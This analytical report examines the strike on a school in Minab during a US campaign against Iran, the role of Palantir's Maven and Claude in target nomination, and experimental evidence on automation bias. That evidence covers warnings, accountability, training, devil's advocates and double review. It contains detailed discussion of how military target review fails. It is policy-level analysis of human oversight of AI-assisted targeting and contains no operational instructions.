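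There are reasons to doubt that the old team would have prevented the strike. The database entry was already wrong when the Center opened in 2023, and it stayed wrong while the Center grew to 40 people. Ten officers splitting 1,000 targets, at ten minutes per target, would have needed about 17 hours each, which is feasible over several days but not overnight. One officer would have needed about four weeks of daily six-hour shifts. A defence official also told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

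The Center has since developed an AI assistant for the same kind of work. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 per cent, which would turn a ten-hour job into an 18-minute one. That figure measures speed, and an assistant that relied on the no-strike list would still miss a school that nobody had added to it.

### Expecting Maven to raise the alarm

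Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, and it did not. Of the details in Erfan's summary, this is the most relevant to automation bias.

If they skipped a check for that reason, they made an error of omission, because they took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. To detect the problem, they needed to know whether Maven compared old records with newer evidence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company's description is right, some staff were relying on a check that nobody had assigned to the software. A command could have discovered this before the war by planting a few records it knew were out of date and seeing whether an alert appeared. Palantir later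 added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

The case is an imperfect example of automation bias because people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, in a database that predates Maven by decades. It is also uncertain whether software helped nominate the school as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Barnes and colleagues describe Claude as helping officers find points of interest without directly creating targets. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that the building was taken from an old contingency plan, but this is informed speculation.

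The diagnosis depends on how the school became a target. If Maven drew the school from the database and recommended it, the officers who approved it also made an error of commission. If the target came from a plan prepared earlier, Maven may have contributed only by failing to issue an alert.

Nobody has shown that staff would have checked the building without Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Barnes and colleagues write that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, much as some staff in 2026 reportedly relied on software.

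The accounts from July and September are also hard to reconcile. In the July account, commanders bypassed alerts, while in the September account, staff waited for a flag that never came. Both could be true if the alerts gave only the age of the records, while staff expected Maven to find the contradiction between the label and the playground. Both could also be true if the alerts reached senior commanders but not the people preparing the files. The difference matters because a new warning function would help staff who saw no warning but would do little to stop commanders who bypassed one.

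### Human error, or too much reliance on AI?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, also blamed the people who build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. That argument is reasonable for software told to make the search, but software that takes its facts from the target database would repeat the error, and do so faster, which is Crootof's concern.

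According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the internal review were by September listing over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. They had six more months of investigation to draw on than the officials in March, who had stressed that their findings were preliminary.

Human error explains how a school came to carry a military label, and reliance on Maven is one possible explanation of why nobody removed the label in time. The evidence for human error is strong because the imagery is public and several news organisations have reported the outdated data. The evidence for reliance on Maven is much weaker. It rests on what some staff reportedly expected, and no published evidence shows how many shared that expectation or which checks they skipped. Crootof would blame the Pentagon for dismantling its own procedures for avoiding such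 mistakes, rather than the software or individual analysts.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill such jobs. He also told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review.

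Speed was the main worry at a congressional hearing on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Minab strike partly supports them, because officers approved it and their approval did not protect the school. Haste can explain why the final checks failed. But the entry had been wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry, so haste does not explain why the earlier reviews failed.

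### What the military has examined since

Within a week, the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally conducts a thorough review of all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that this was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it, because the case had to be examined by a body that had no part in the strike.

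The officer leading that investigation submitted a report to Central Command in April. In May, Cooper said that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Hegseth has promised to disclose the report "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month.

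The delay affects reviewers as well as the public. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while American forces were still choosing targets in Iran. An analyst checking another old entry could not use those findings to learn which step had failed at Minab.

Nobody outside the military can tell how many similar errors passed the same review. In May, Cooper knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from the use of 13,629 munitions, and said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on other schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured, but its count does not show how many began with a wrong entry on a target list.

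## Does telling a reviewer to look for errors improve detection?

After a failure like Minab, the easiest change a command could make is to give the same analyst a different instruction and keep the screen and file as they were. Researchers have tested instructions ranging from a sentence warning that the software can be wrong to an explicit order to find faults. Nearly all the participants were students, online volunteers or civilian professionals. The instructions helped in some experiments and had no effect in others. Few experiments collected enough data to show whether participants had become better at telling wrong answers from right ones or only more willing to reject answers.

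### Warnings that the machine can be wrong

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease by judging which colour was more common. A label above each picture gave an AI's answer. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 pictures, and the ten it got wrong all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours.

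In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be wrong and biased. The last column below covers pictures that were as finely balanced as the ten, but on which the AI was right.

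| Experiment | What people were told | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 80% | 6% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% |
| 2 | General warning | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | No warning | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 68% | 5% |
| 3 | No warning | 65% | 3% |

In the first two experiments, the warned participants caught more errors and rejected hardly any more correct advice, so their sensitivity (d′) seems to have risen. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 2.6 with the "20% wrong" message and 2.2 with no message in the first experiment, and 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it in the second. In the third, d′ was 2.1 with the warning and 2.3 without it. The second and third experiments used the same wording for the warning, so a general warning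 does not work reliably.

It is also uncertain whether saying "20% wrong" works better than saying "80% correct", because those two groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group differed clearly only from the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the task. By then, the students told nothing had begun to follow the AI more, while the others had stayed as cautious as before.

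Those uninformed students knew roughly how often the AI erred but still accepted many of its errors. At the end, they estimated that it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17 per cent than either of the other groups' estimates. A targeting analyst who knows a system's error rate may also accept many of its errors.

The third experiment included a group who worked without the AI. They misjudged only 4 per cent of the pictures that the AI mislabelled for the others, so the pictures were clear enough to judge without help. People who saw the AI's wrong labels misjudged about a third of these pictures, whether or not they had read the warning. The warning may have helped later. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24 per cent of such pictures, compared with 15 per cent for those who had read the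 warning and 6 per cent for those who had never had the AI.

A warning can also make people check more without making them choose better. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to an applicant's details.

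One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group, and picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.10. For the second job, they picked 4.39, compared with 4.46. Neither difference in the number of suitable applicants picked was statistically significant.

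Everyone had to pick exactly five applicants, so nobody could improve their score just by being more willing to reject people. The score therefore measures how well people told good applicants from bad ones, and the warning did not measurably improve it. The experiment may have missed a small effect, since each group had only about 30 people and the control group already scored close to the maximum. In both tasks, people who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants.

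The warned group also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 on average, against 3.7 in the control group. The difference partly reflects the extra checking, because in two of the four questions behind that rating, people reported whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. But a commander could not assume that reviewers who feel they were thorough have caught more errors.

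### Making reviewers answer for the decision

Besides warning reviewers about the machine, commands can tell them that they will have to answer for their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues tried this with a third group, telling participants that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

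Afterwards, these participants agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible. But the software's click log showed no significant increase in checking, and their choices were no better. Because the number of picks was fixed, this means that sensitivity did not measurably improve, as with the warning.

The effect of accountability may depend on what people are accountable for. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable only for how it turned out. That distinction does not fully explain their own result, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that people in an experiment may already expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

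In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick varied what people had to account for while using an imperfect automated aid. Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If this is also true of targeting staff, commanders who question analysts only about their backlog should not expect accountability to make them more accurate.

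Airline pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

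*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* used the task closest to targeting, a simulated combat identification exercise in which 52 students had an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This is encouraging, but each combination of conditions had only about 13 students. The total number of errors also cannot show whether accountable students discriminated better or only changed which kind of mistake they made.

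In a targeting cell, analysts are seldom blamed equally for wrongful strikes and lost targets. An analyst who expects an inquiry after a wrongful strike, but no questions about a lost target, has a reason to reject more nominations, correct and incorrect alike. If superiors complain only about lost targets, the analyst has a reason to approve more. In either case, accountability could move the rejection threshold without improving sensitivity.

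### Training in how people and machines fail

Telling people to verify can have little effect. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simplified flight simulation. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge had reached its danger zone or when they had passed a marked point on a map. It gave six alerts that the gauges or map contradicted, and it missed six real events. The researchers had told all the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

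The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's directions and a second group that they had to. Like the second group, a third had to check everything, but the researchers first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error this causes, and said how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 | Detection rate |
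|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the students who had learned about the errors did significantly better than the others. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction, and it made no difference.

None of the training reduced errors of omission. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever instructions they had received. These events were easy to see, since students without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 out of six in an earlier experiment with the same simulation. Students with an aid missed 2.44 in that experiment. A wrong direction gives people something to check at a particular moment, but to catch an unannounced event they have to keep watching without a prompt. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick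 also concluded in a journal article that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

Skitka's results do not show how many correct directions each group ignored, so nobody can calculate d′ from them. Sensitivity probably rose, because the gauges were perfectly accurate and anyone who looked at them could tell the wrong directions from the right ones. A reviewer with an out-of-date target record has no equally accurate source to check.

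Training reduced automation bias in Skitka's experiment but did not prevent it, since the best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directions. This is consistent with the review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

People can experience an aid's failures instead of hearing about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A diagnostic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

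In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eight in ten of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second overlooked it. The first group apparently learned more from seeing one real failure than from the warning.

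At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups. Experience of missed alarms had taught students to watch for them, but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment of theirs, where students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Similarly, in the visual searches, seeding one letter did not help people find the other. For a targeting cell, these results suggest that practice with mislabelled vehicles may do little to help analysts catch outdated records, and that practice with either error will not make them look for a clinic that the software omitted.

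The students' checking habits did predict who would catch the wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, those who later caught it had looked at 89 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it. But one in five of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading that proved the diagnosis wrong.

With only 23 students in the analysis, these percentages are uncertain. The researchers also did not count how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether experience of failure improved their judgement or made them suspicious of everything. General suspicion would not have been enough to do well on the missed alarms, though, because students had to notice a real fault themselves.

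### Making people think before they agree

Reviewers who have been warned or trained still decide when to think harder, but some designs take that choice away. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace to make a meal healthier. One design withheld the AI's suggestion until people had given their own answer, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

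People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation. That result alone does not show whether they had become better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

Across their 35 studies, Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI's output is often not enough to reduce automation bias and can even strengthen misplaced trust. They also found that people who put more effort into verification are less likely to accept wrong recommendations, so they want explanations that prompt users to check for themselves. Extra time alone is unlikely to prompt this checking, since forcing people to wait did not eliminate the prevalence effect in visual search.

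Psychologists have also tested a technique called "considering the opposite". In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposing results. Students who were asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible still favoured the study they agreed with. They favoured it less when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

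The technique also works on numerical estimates. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price that was too high or too low. The experts' estimates shifted towards the suggested price, but they shifted less if the researchers had asked for reasons why that price might be wrong.

A target reviewer could similarly imagine that the software had labelled the warehouse a flour store, then ask which parts of the file would contradict that label. If nothing would, the file does not support "munitions store" either. This question is more useful than a request to be critical because it gives the reviewer a specific comparison to make and can expose a lack of evidence as well as a contradiction.

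Neither experiment asked people to accept or reject a machine's answers, so neither measured detection or false-rejection rates. Resisting a suggested value helps only when the value is wrong, and an analyst who has practised arguing against every label will sometimes reject a correct one.

### Orders to find faults

The best evidence for explicitly telling reviewers to look for errors comes from software development, where programmers routinely read each other's changes before adding them to a product. They often miss even well-known security flaws that are easy to detect. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, suspected that attitude and habit were part of the reason. They ran an online experiment with 150 participants, mostly experienced professionals, and explicitly asked some to focus on security while reviewing code.

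Telling participants to look for flaws made them about eight times as likely to find one. Analyses of this kind usually express such ratios in odds. If this one did, the instruction would raise a programmer's chance of finding a flaw from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 67 per cent (odds of 2 to 1). Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in that code.

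This effect is much larger than that of any of the warnings. Participants had to find the flaw itself, so they could not have achieved this by rejecting code indiscriminately, and the instruction probably made them better at noticing this kind of flaw. However, the number of flaws found does not show how much of the gain came from greater sensitivity, because people looking for security problems may also object more often to harmless code. They may also overlook other faults while concentrating on security.

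The instruction may have had such a large effect because it changed what people were looking for. A programmer doing an ordinary code review may check whether the change works and is easy to read. Similarly, an analyst who checks whether a target folder is complete may never ask whether the building is still a barracks.

People whose job is already to find faults may gain less from being told to look for them. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They planted nine major errors in each of three papers and trained some reviewers after the first paper, either at a workshop or with materials to study at home.

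The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect. Even on the third paper, the average reviewer missed two-thirds of the major errors, despite having the full text and being asked to criticize it. Every paper contained planted errors, so the experiment cannot separate reviewers' ability to detect errors from their willingness to report them.

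Medical papers are long, and reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection. If so, counting the errors they listed is a harsher test than counting the bad papers they rejected. In targeting, one sound objection may be enough to stop a strike. A reviewer who notices an outdated photograph but misses a wrong coordinate has still caught the faulty nomination, unless an analyst replaces only the photograph and resubmits the file.

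The peer reviewers also needed to understand research methods to recognise many of the errors, much as Beck and colleagues' online workers needed to know the reporting rules. Telling reviewers to look for errors does not give them that knowledge, so an analyst who does not know what an ordinary clinic looks like from above will still not recognise one.

None of these experiments made the comparison most useful for target review. For that comparison, researchers would give all reviewers the same AI nominations, including enough correct ones to count false rejections, and ask half of the reviewers to approve or reject each nomination and the other half to find what was wrong with it. The programming experiment comes closest, but its participants reviewed code changes rather than an AI's verdicts.

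### Where the evidence has to be

Telling reviewers to look for errors can help them catch a wrong nomination only if evidence of the mistake exists and they look at it, recognise what it means and act on it. Participants in the medical task had the evidence in front of them, so an instruction only had to make them trust what they saw. In the task with applicants, participants also had to open the applicants' details, which were one or two clicks away. The peer reviewers had every page, but many did not recognise the errors.

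In an invented example, 100 nominations are wrong. In 40 cases the first screen contains evidence of the mistake, in another 40 the evidence is in a second source that takes several minutes to open, and in the remaining 20 no available source contains any. Under ordinary approval, the reviewer rejects 50 per cent of the errors that are visible on the first screen and opens the second source 25 per cent of the time. When ordered to find faults, the reviewer rejects 75 per cent of the visible errors and opens the second source 60 per cent of the time. The reviewer always recognises a mistake in the second source, and rejects 5 per cent of nominations when they have seen nothing against them.

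| Where the evidence is | Wrong nominations | Rejected under ordinary approval | Rejected when told to find faults | Told to find faults, but without time to open the second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Second source | 40 | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| No available source | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 56 | 33 |

Telling reviewers to look for errors raises the detection rate from 33 to 56 per cent when they have enough time, without increasing false rejections. If they have no time to open the second source, the rate falls to 33 per cent, the same as for ordinary approval with enough time. The instruction does not help with the 20 errors for which there is no evidence in either case.

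Telling analysts to find errors might have led them to notice the playground at Minab, but probably not to look in a separate tool for the 2019 note. Telling them to compare a recent image of each building with its listed function, and to search the other databases for its location, would have covered both.

Reviewers may not follow even a specific instruction. The students in Skitka's experiment knew which gauges to check, but those ordered to check them did little better than those who simply had the option. A command that changes its instructions should therefore record which sources analysts open and for how long. That record would show within days whether analysts were checking more, but finding out whether they were catching more errors would require nominations with known answers.

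## Do appointed challengers and second reviewers catch more errors?

An analyst told to find faults may drift back to confirming labels when the queue gets long. A command can instead appoint someone else as a devil's advocate to argue against the target, or ask another analyst to judge the file without seeing the first verdict. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has also used software to search for reasons not to attack. Researchers have studied all of these approaches, but seldom by planting errors and counting how many of them people find. Experiments with devil's advocates mostly measured the quality of plans and ideas, so the best detection figures come from radiology, where two doctors often read the same image.

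### Appointed objectors

Management researchers did much of the early work on appointed challengers. In a typical experiment, participants read an expert's plan for a company. Some also read a devil's advocate's critique of it, while others read a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of conflict in teams, it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people without one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had worked better than relying on an expert alone.

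The critique takes time, however. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no single right answer. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. The quality score doesn't show how many wrong assumptions a group discarded or how many sound ones it lost.

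The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that playing devil's advocate works as well as disagreeing sincerely. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people also preferred a low sum. In some versions, another person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases, and the researchers had written them in advance. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate in their earlier study mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

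Nemeth and colleagues then tested whether it mattered if people knew what a devil's advocate really believed. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and others did not know. People produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three kinds of advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. If the same thing happens in a targeting cell, a commander who has answered an appointed objector could become more confident in a wrong target.

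Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, measured what information people chose to look for, which is closer to target review. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, others were split, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, probably because people who meet real disagreement feel less sure and so have more reason to look further.

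Disagreement can also lead to the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups that initially agreed on a weaker candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed did better, even if every member had started with a wrong choice, and better still if one member already favoured the best candidate. American intelligence on Minab was similarly divided. One analyst had noted the school, but the people developing targets did not know about it. A disagreement between two target developers could have helped only if it led one of them to that analyst or the note.

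A command can have several analysts each write down, before they talk, how likely a target is to be wrong, and then have the most doubtful one argue the case against it. This finds sincere doubt, which a command cannot order. The doubt is also evidence in itself, because analysts with any skill will sincerely doubt wrong nominations more often than correct ones. When an appointed advocate must object to every nomination, only the content of the objections can help the commander.

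### Structured techniques for analysts

Intelligence agencies have also tried methods that make analysts challenge their own conclusions. The best-known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then tries to rule explanations out and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

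For the warehouse, the explanations might be a munitions store, a flour store and an empty building. A long, low roof fits all three, so it should not count in favour of any of them. Daily lorry traffic counts against an empty building but does not help distinguish a munitions store from a flour store. An analyst who fills in the table may find that only an old database record in the file supports "munitions store" over "flour store".

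Trials of the method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it in 2008 with a case about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a more relevant test in 2018. Fifty intelligence analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using information about how common characteristics were in each tribe. Half the analysts had recently learned the method and used it on the task. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts. In a related 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported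 that the trained analysts had not followed all the steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it made judgements less consistent and increased error.

These trials scored probabilities, not decisions to approve or reject, so they do not provide detection rates. They do cast doubt on whether filling in a table makes an analyst more accurate. Mandel and colleagues found a much larger benefit from adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, which is also why a second reviewer helps.

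### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of wrong nominations, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss 16 per cent. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 28 per cent (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.60).

Suppose a batch of 1,000 nominations contains 100 errors, each reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the correct nominations, and the same correlation applies to these wrongful rejections. The last row adds an arbiter, who examines only the files on which the reviewers disagree and settles 80 per cent of them correctly.

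| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct nominations rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can reject | 84 | 88 |
| Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5, either can reject | 72 | 66 |
| Two independent reviewers and an arbiter | 74 | 19 |

Letting either reviewer reject a file lowers the rejection threshold of the whole process, so one reviewer could make some of the extra catches by lowering their own threshold. One reviewer with the same d′ who did this until they rejected 88 correct nominations would catch about 73 errors. Two independent reviewers catch 84, so about 11 of their 24 extra catches come from better discrimination. With a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers, about 5 of the 12 extra catches do.

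Correlation also increases the time needed for each extra catch. The second reviewer needs to read only the 895 files that the first approved, which takes about 149 hours at ten minutes each. That is roughly six hours per extra catch if the reviewers are independent and twelve if the correlation is 0.5.

Shared evidence alone can produce a correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' misses. Suppose nothing in the file reveals 25 of the 100 errors, so everyone misses them, and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the other 75. Each reviewer then misses 40 errors, and together they miss 28, as in the earlier calculation. A third reviewer would reduce the total only to about 26, and no number of reviewers using the same file could bring it below 25. But if the second reviewer had a fresh source that revealed four-fifths of the hidden errors, the two would together miss only eight.

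De Dreu and Weingart cite research by John Hollenbeck and colleagues that also suggests a team member is largely redundant when their recommendations closely match a colleague's. For a second review, a command should therefore prefer an analyst with different sources, even a slightly less skilled one, to another expert with the same sources as the first reviewer.

In Minab, an extreme case of shared evidence, several reviews missed the same error. Albergotti reports that the compound was probably on a US list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. If four reviewers each missed 40 per cent of errors independently, all four would miss a given error less than 3 per cent of the time. The shared miss is easier to explain if the reviewers were all relying on the same record. The case is known because review failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers all miss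 the same error.

### Crews and radiologists

Two people reviewing the same machine's output may not judge it independently, even when the evidence is in front of them. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested professional aircrews in a simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews (*Aircrews and Automation Bias*, 2001). Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a difference.

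In the NASA experiment with 144 students, pairs were also as likely as students working alone to follow wrong directions and to miss events that the aid failed to announce. On average, they followed about 54 per cent of the wrong directions. If partners had judged separately and either could have objected, the pairs would have followed only about 29 per cent. The partners shared a display and a task, and each may have assumed that the other was checking.

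Radiologists do better, although their judgements are also far from independent. In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled the evidence in 2008 and found that double reading detected about 8 per cent more cancers than single reading when the readers settled disagreements by discussion or through a third reader. It also slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests.

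If one reader catches 75 per cent of cancers, two readers whose misses are independent would together catch 94 per cent, a quarter more. An increase of only 8 per cent suggests that readers miss many of the same cancers, or that some correct suspicions are overruled in discussion. Detection still improved without more false alarms, which is unusual among the remedies researchers have tested.

This is possible only if the arbiter settles disagreements well. In the table, the arbiter receives only about 134 contested files and can give them far more time than the original reviewers had. An arbiter who decided by tossing a coin would leave the totals at 60 errors caught and 45 correct nominations lost, the same as for one reviewer. In targeting, the arbiter would also need to seek new evidence, because a third person looking at the same unclear photograph will not settle a disagreement over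 it.

### When the second reviewer sees the first approval

A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a target has less reason to look for faults. Suppose each reviewer working alone misses 40 per cent of errors, so that two independent reviewers would both miss 16 per cent. If the second reviewer instead accepts half of the first's approvals without checking and judges the rest independently, the pair will miss 28 per cent. Even a second reviewer who reads every file may be reassured by the earlier approval and need stronger doubts before objecting.

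An experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch in 2023 suggests how this happens. Forty-two people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, while the others saw boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects it found. Towards the end of the task, people working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched a similar amount of each board for a similar time. The people working after the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they looked at, which a log of their mouse movements would not have shown.

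Rob Klompenhouwer and colleagues reported in 2015 that pairs of radiologists working in a Dutch breast screening programme detected a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's verdict. Those pairs also called back more women, so some of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for calling women back.

A second reviewer may be able to infer the first reviewer's verdict even if it is left off the form. If a command saves time by sending the second reviewer only approved files, the reviewer can tell that each one was approved. To hide the verdict, the command would have to mix in some files that the first reviewer rejected, and remove comments, highlighting and any change in the file's status. It should also store both verdicts before the reviewers talk. Discussion can bring out facts that only one of them knows, but afterward the command can't tell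 whether both found the target convincing on their own or one persuaded the other.

A second analyst who hasn't seen the first analyst's verdict may still have seen the machine's. If both analysts see "munitions store, 93%" before they see the image, they may make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other, so the second should judge the image without the label.

### Institutions whose job is to object

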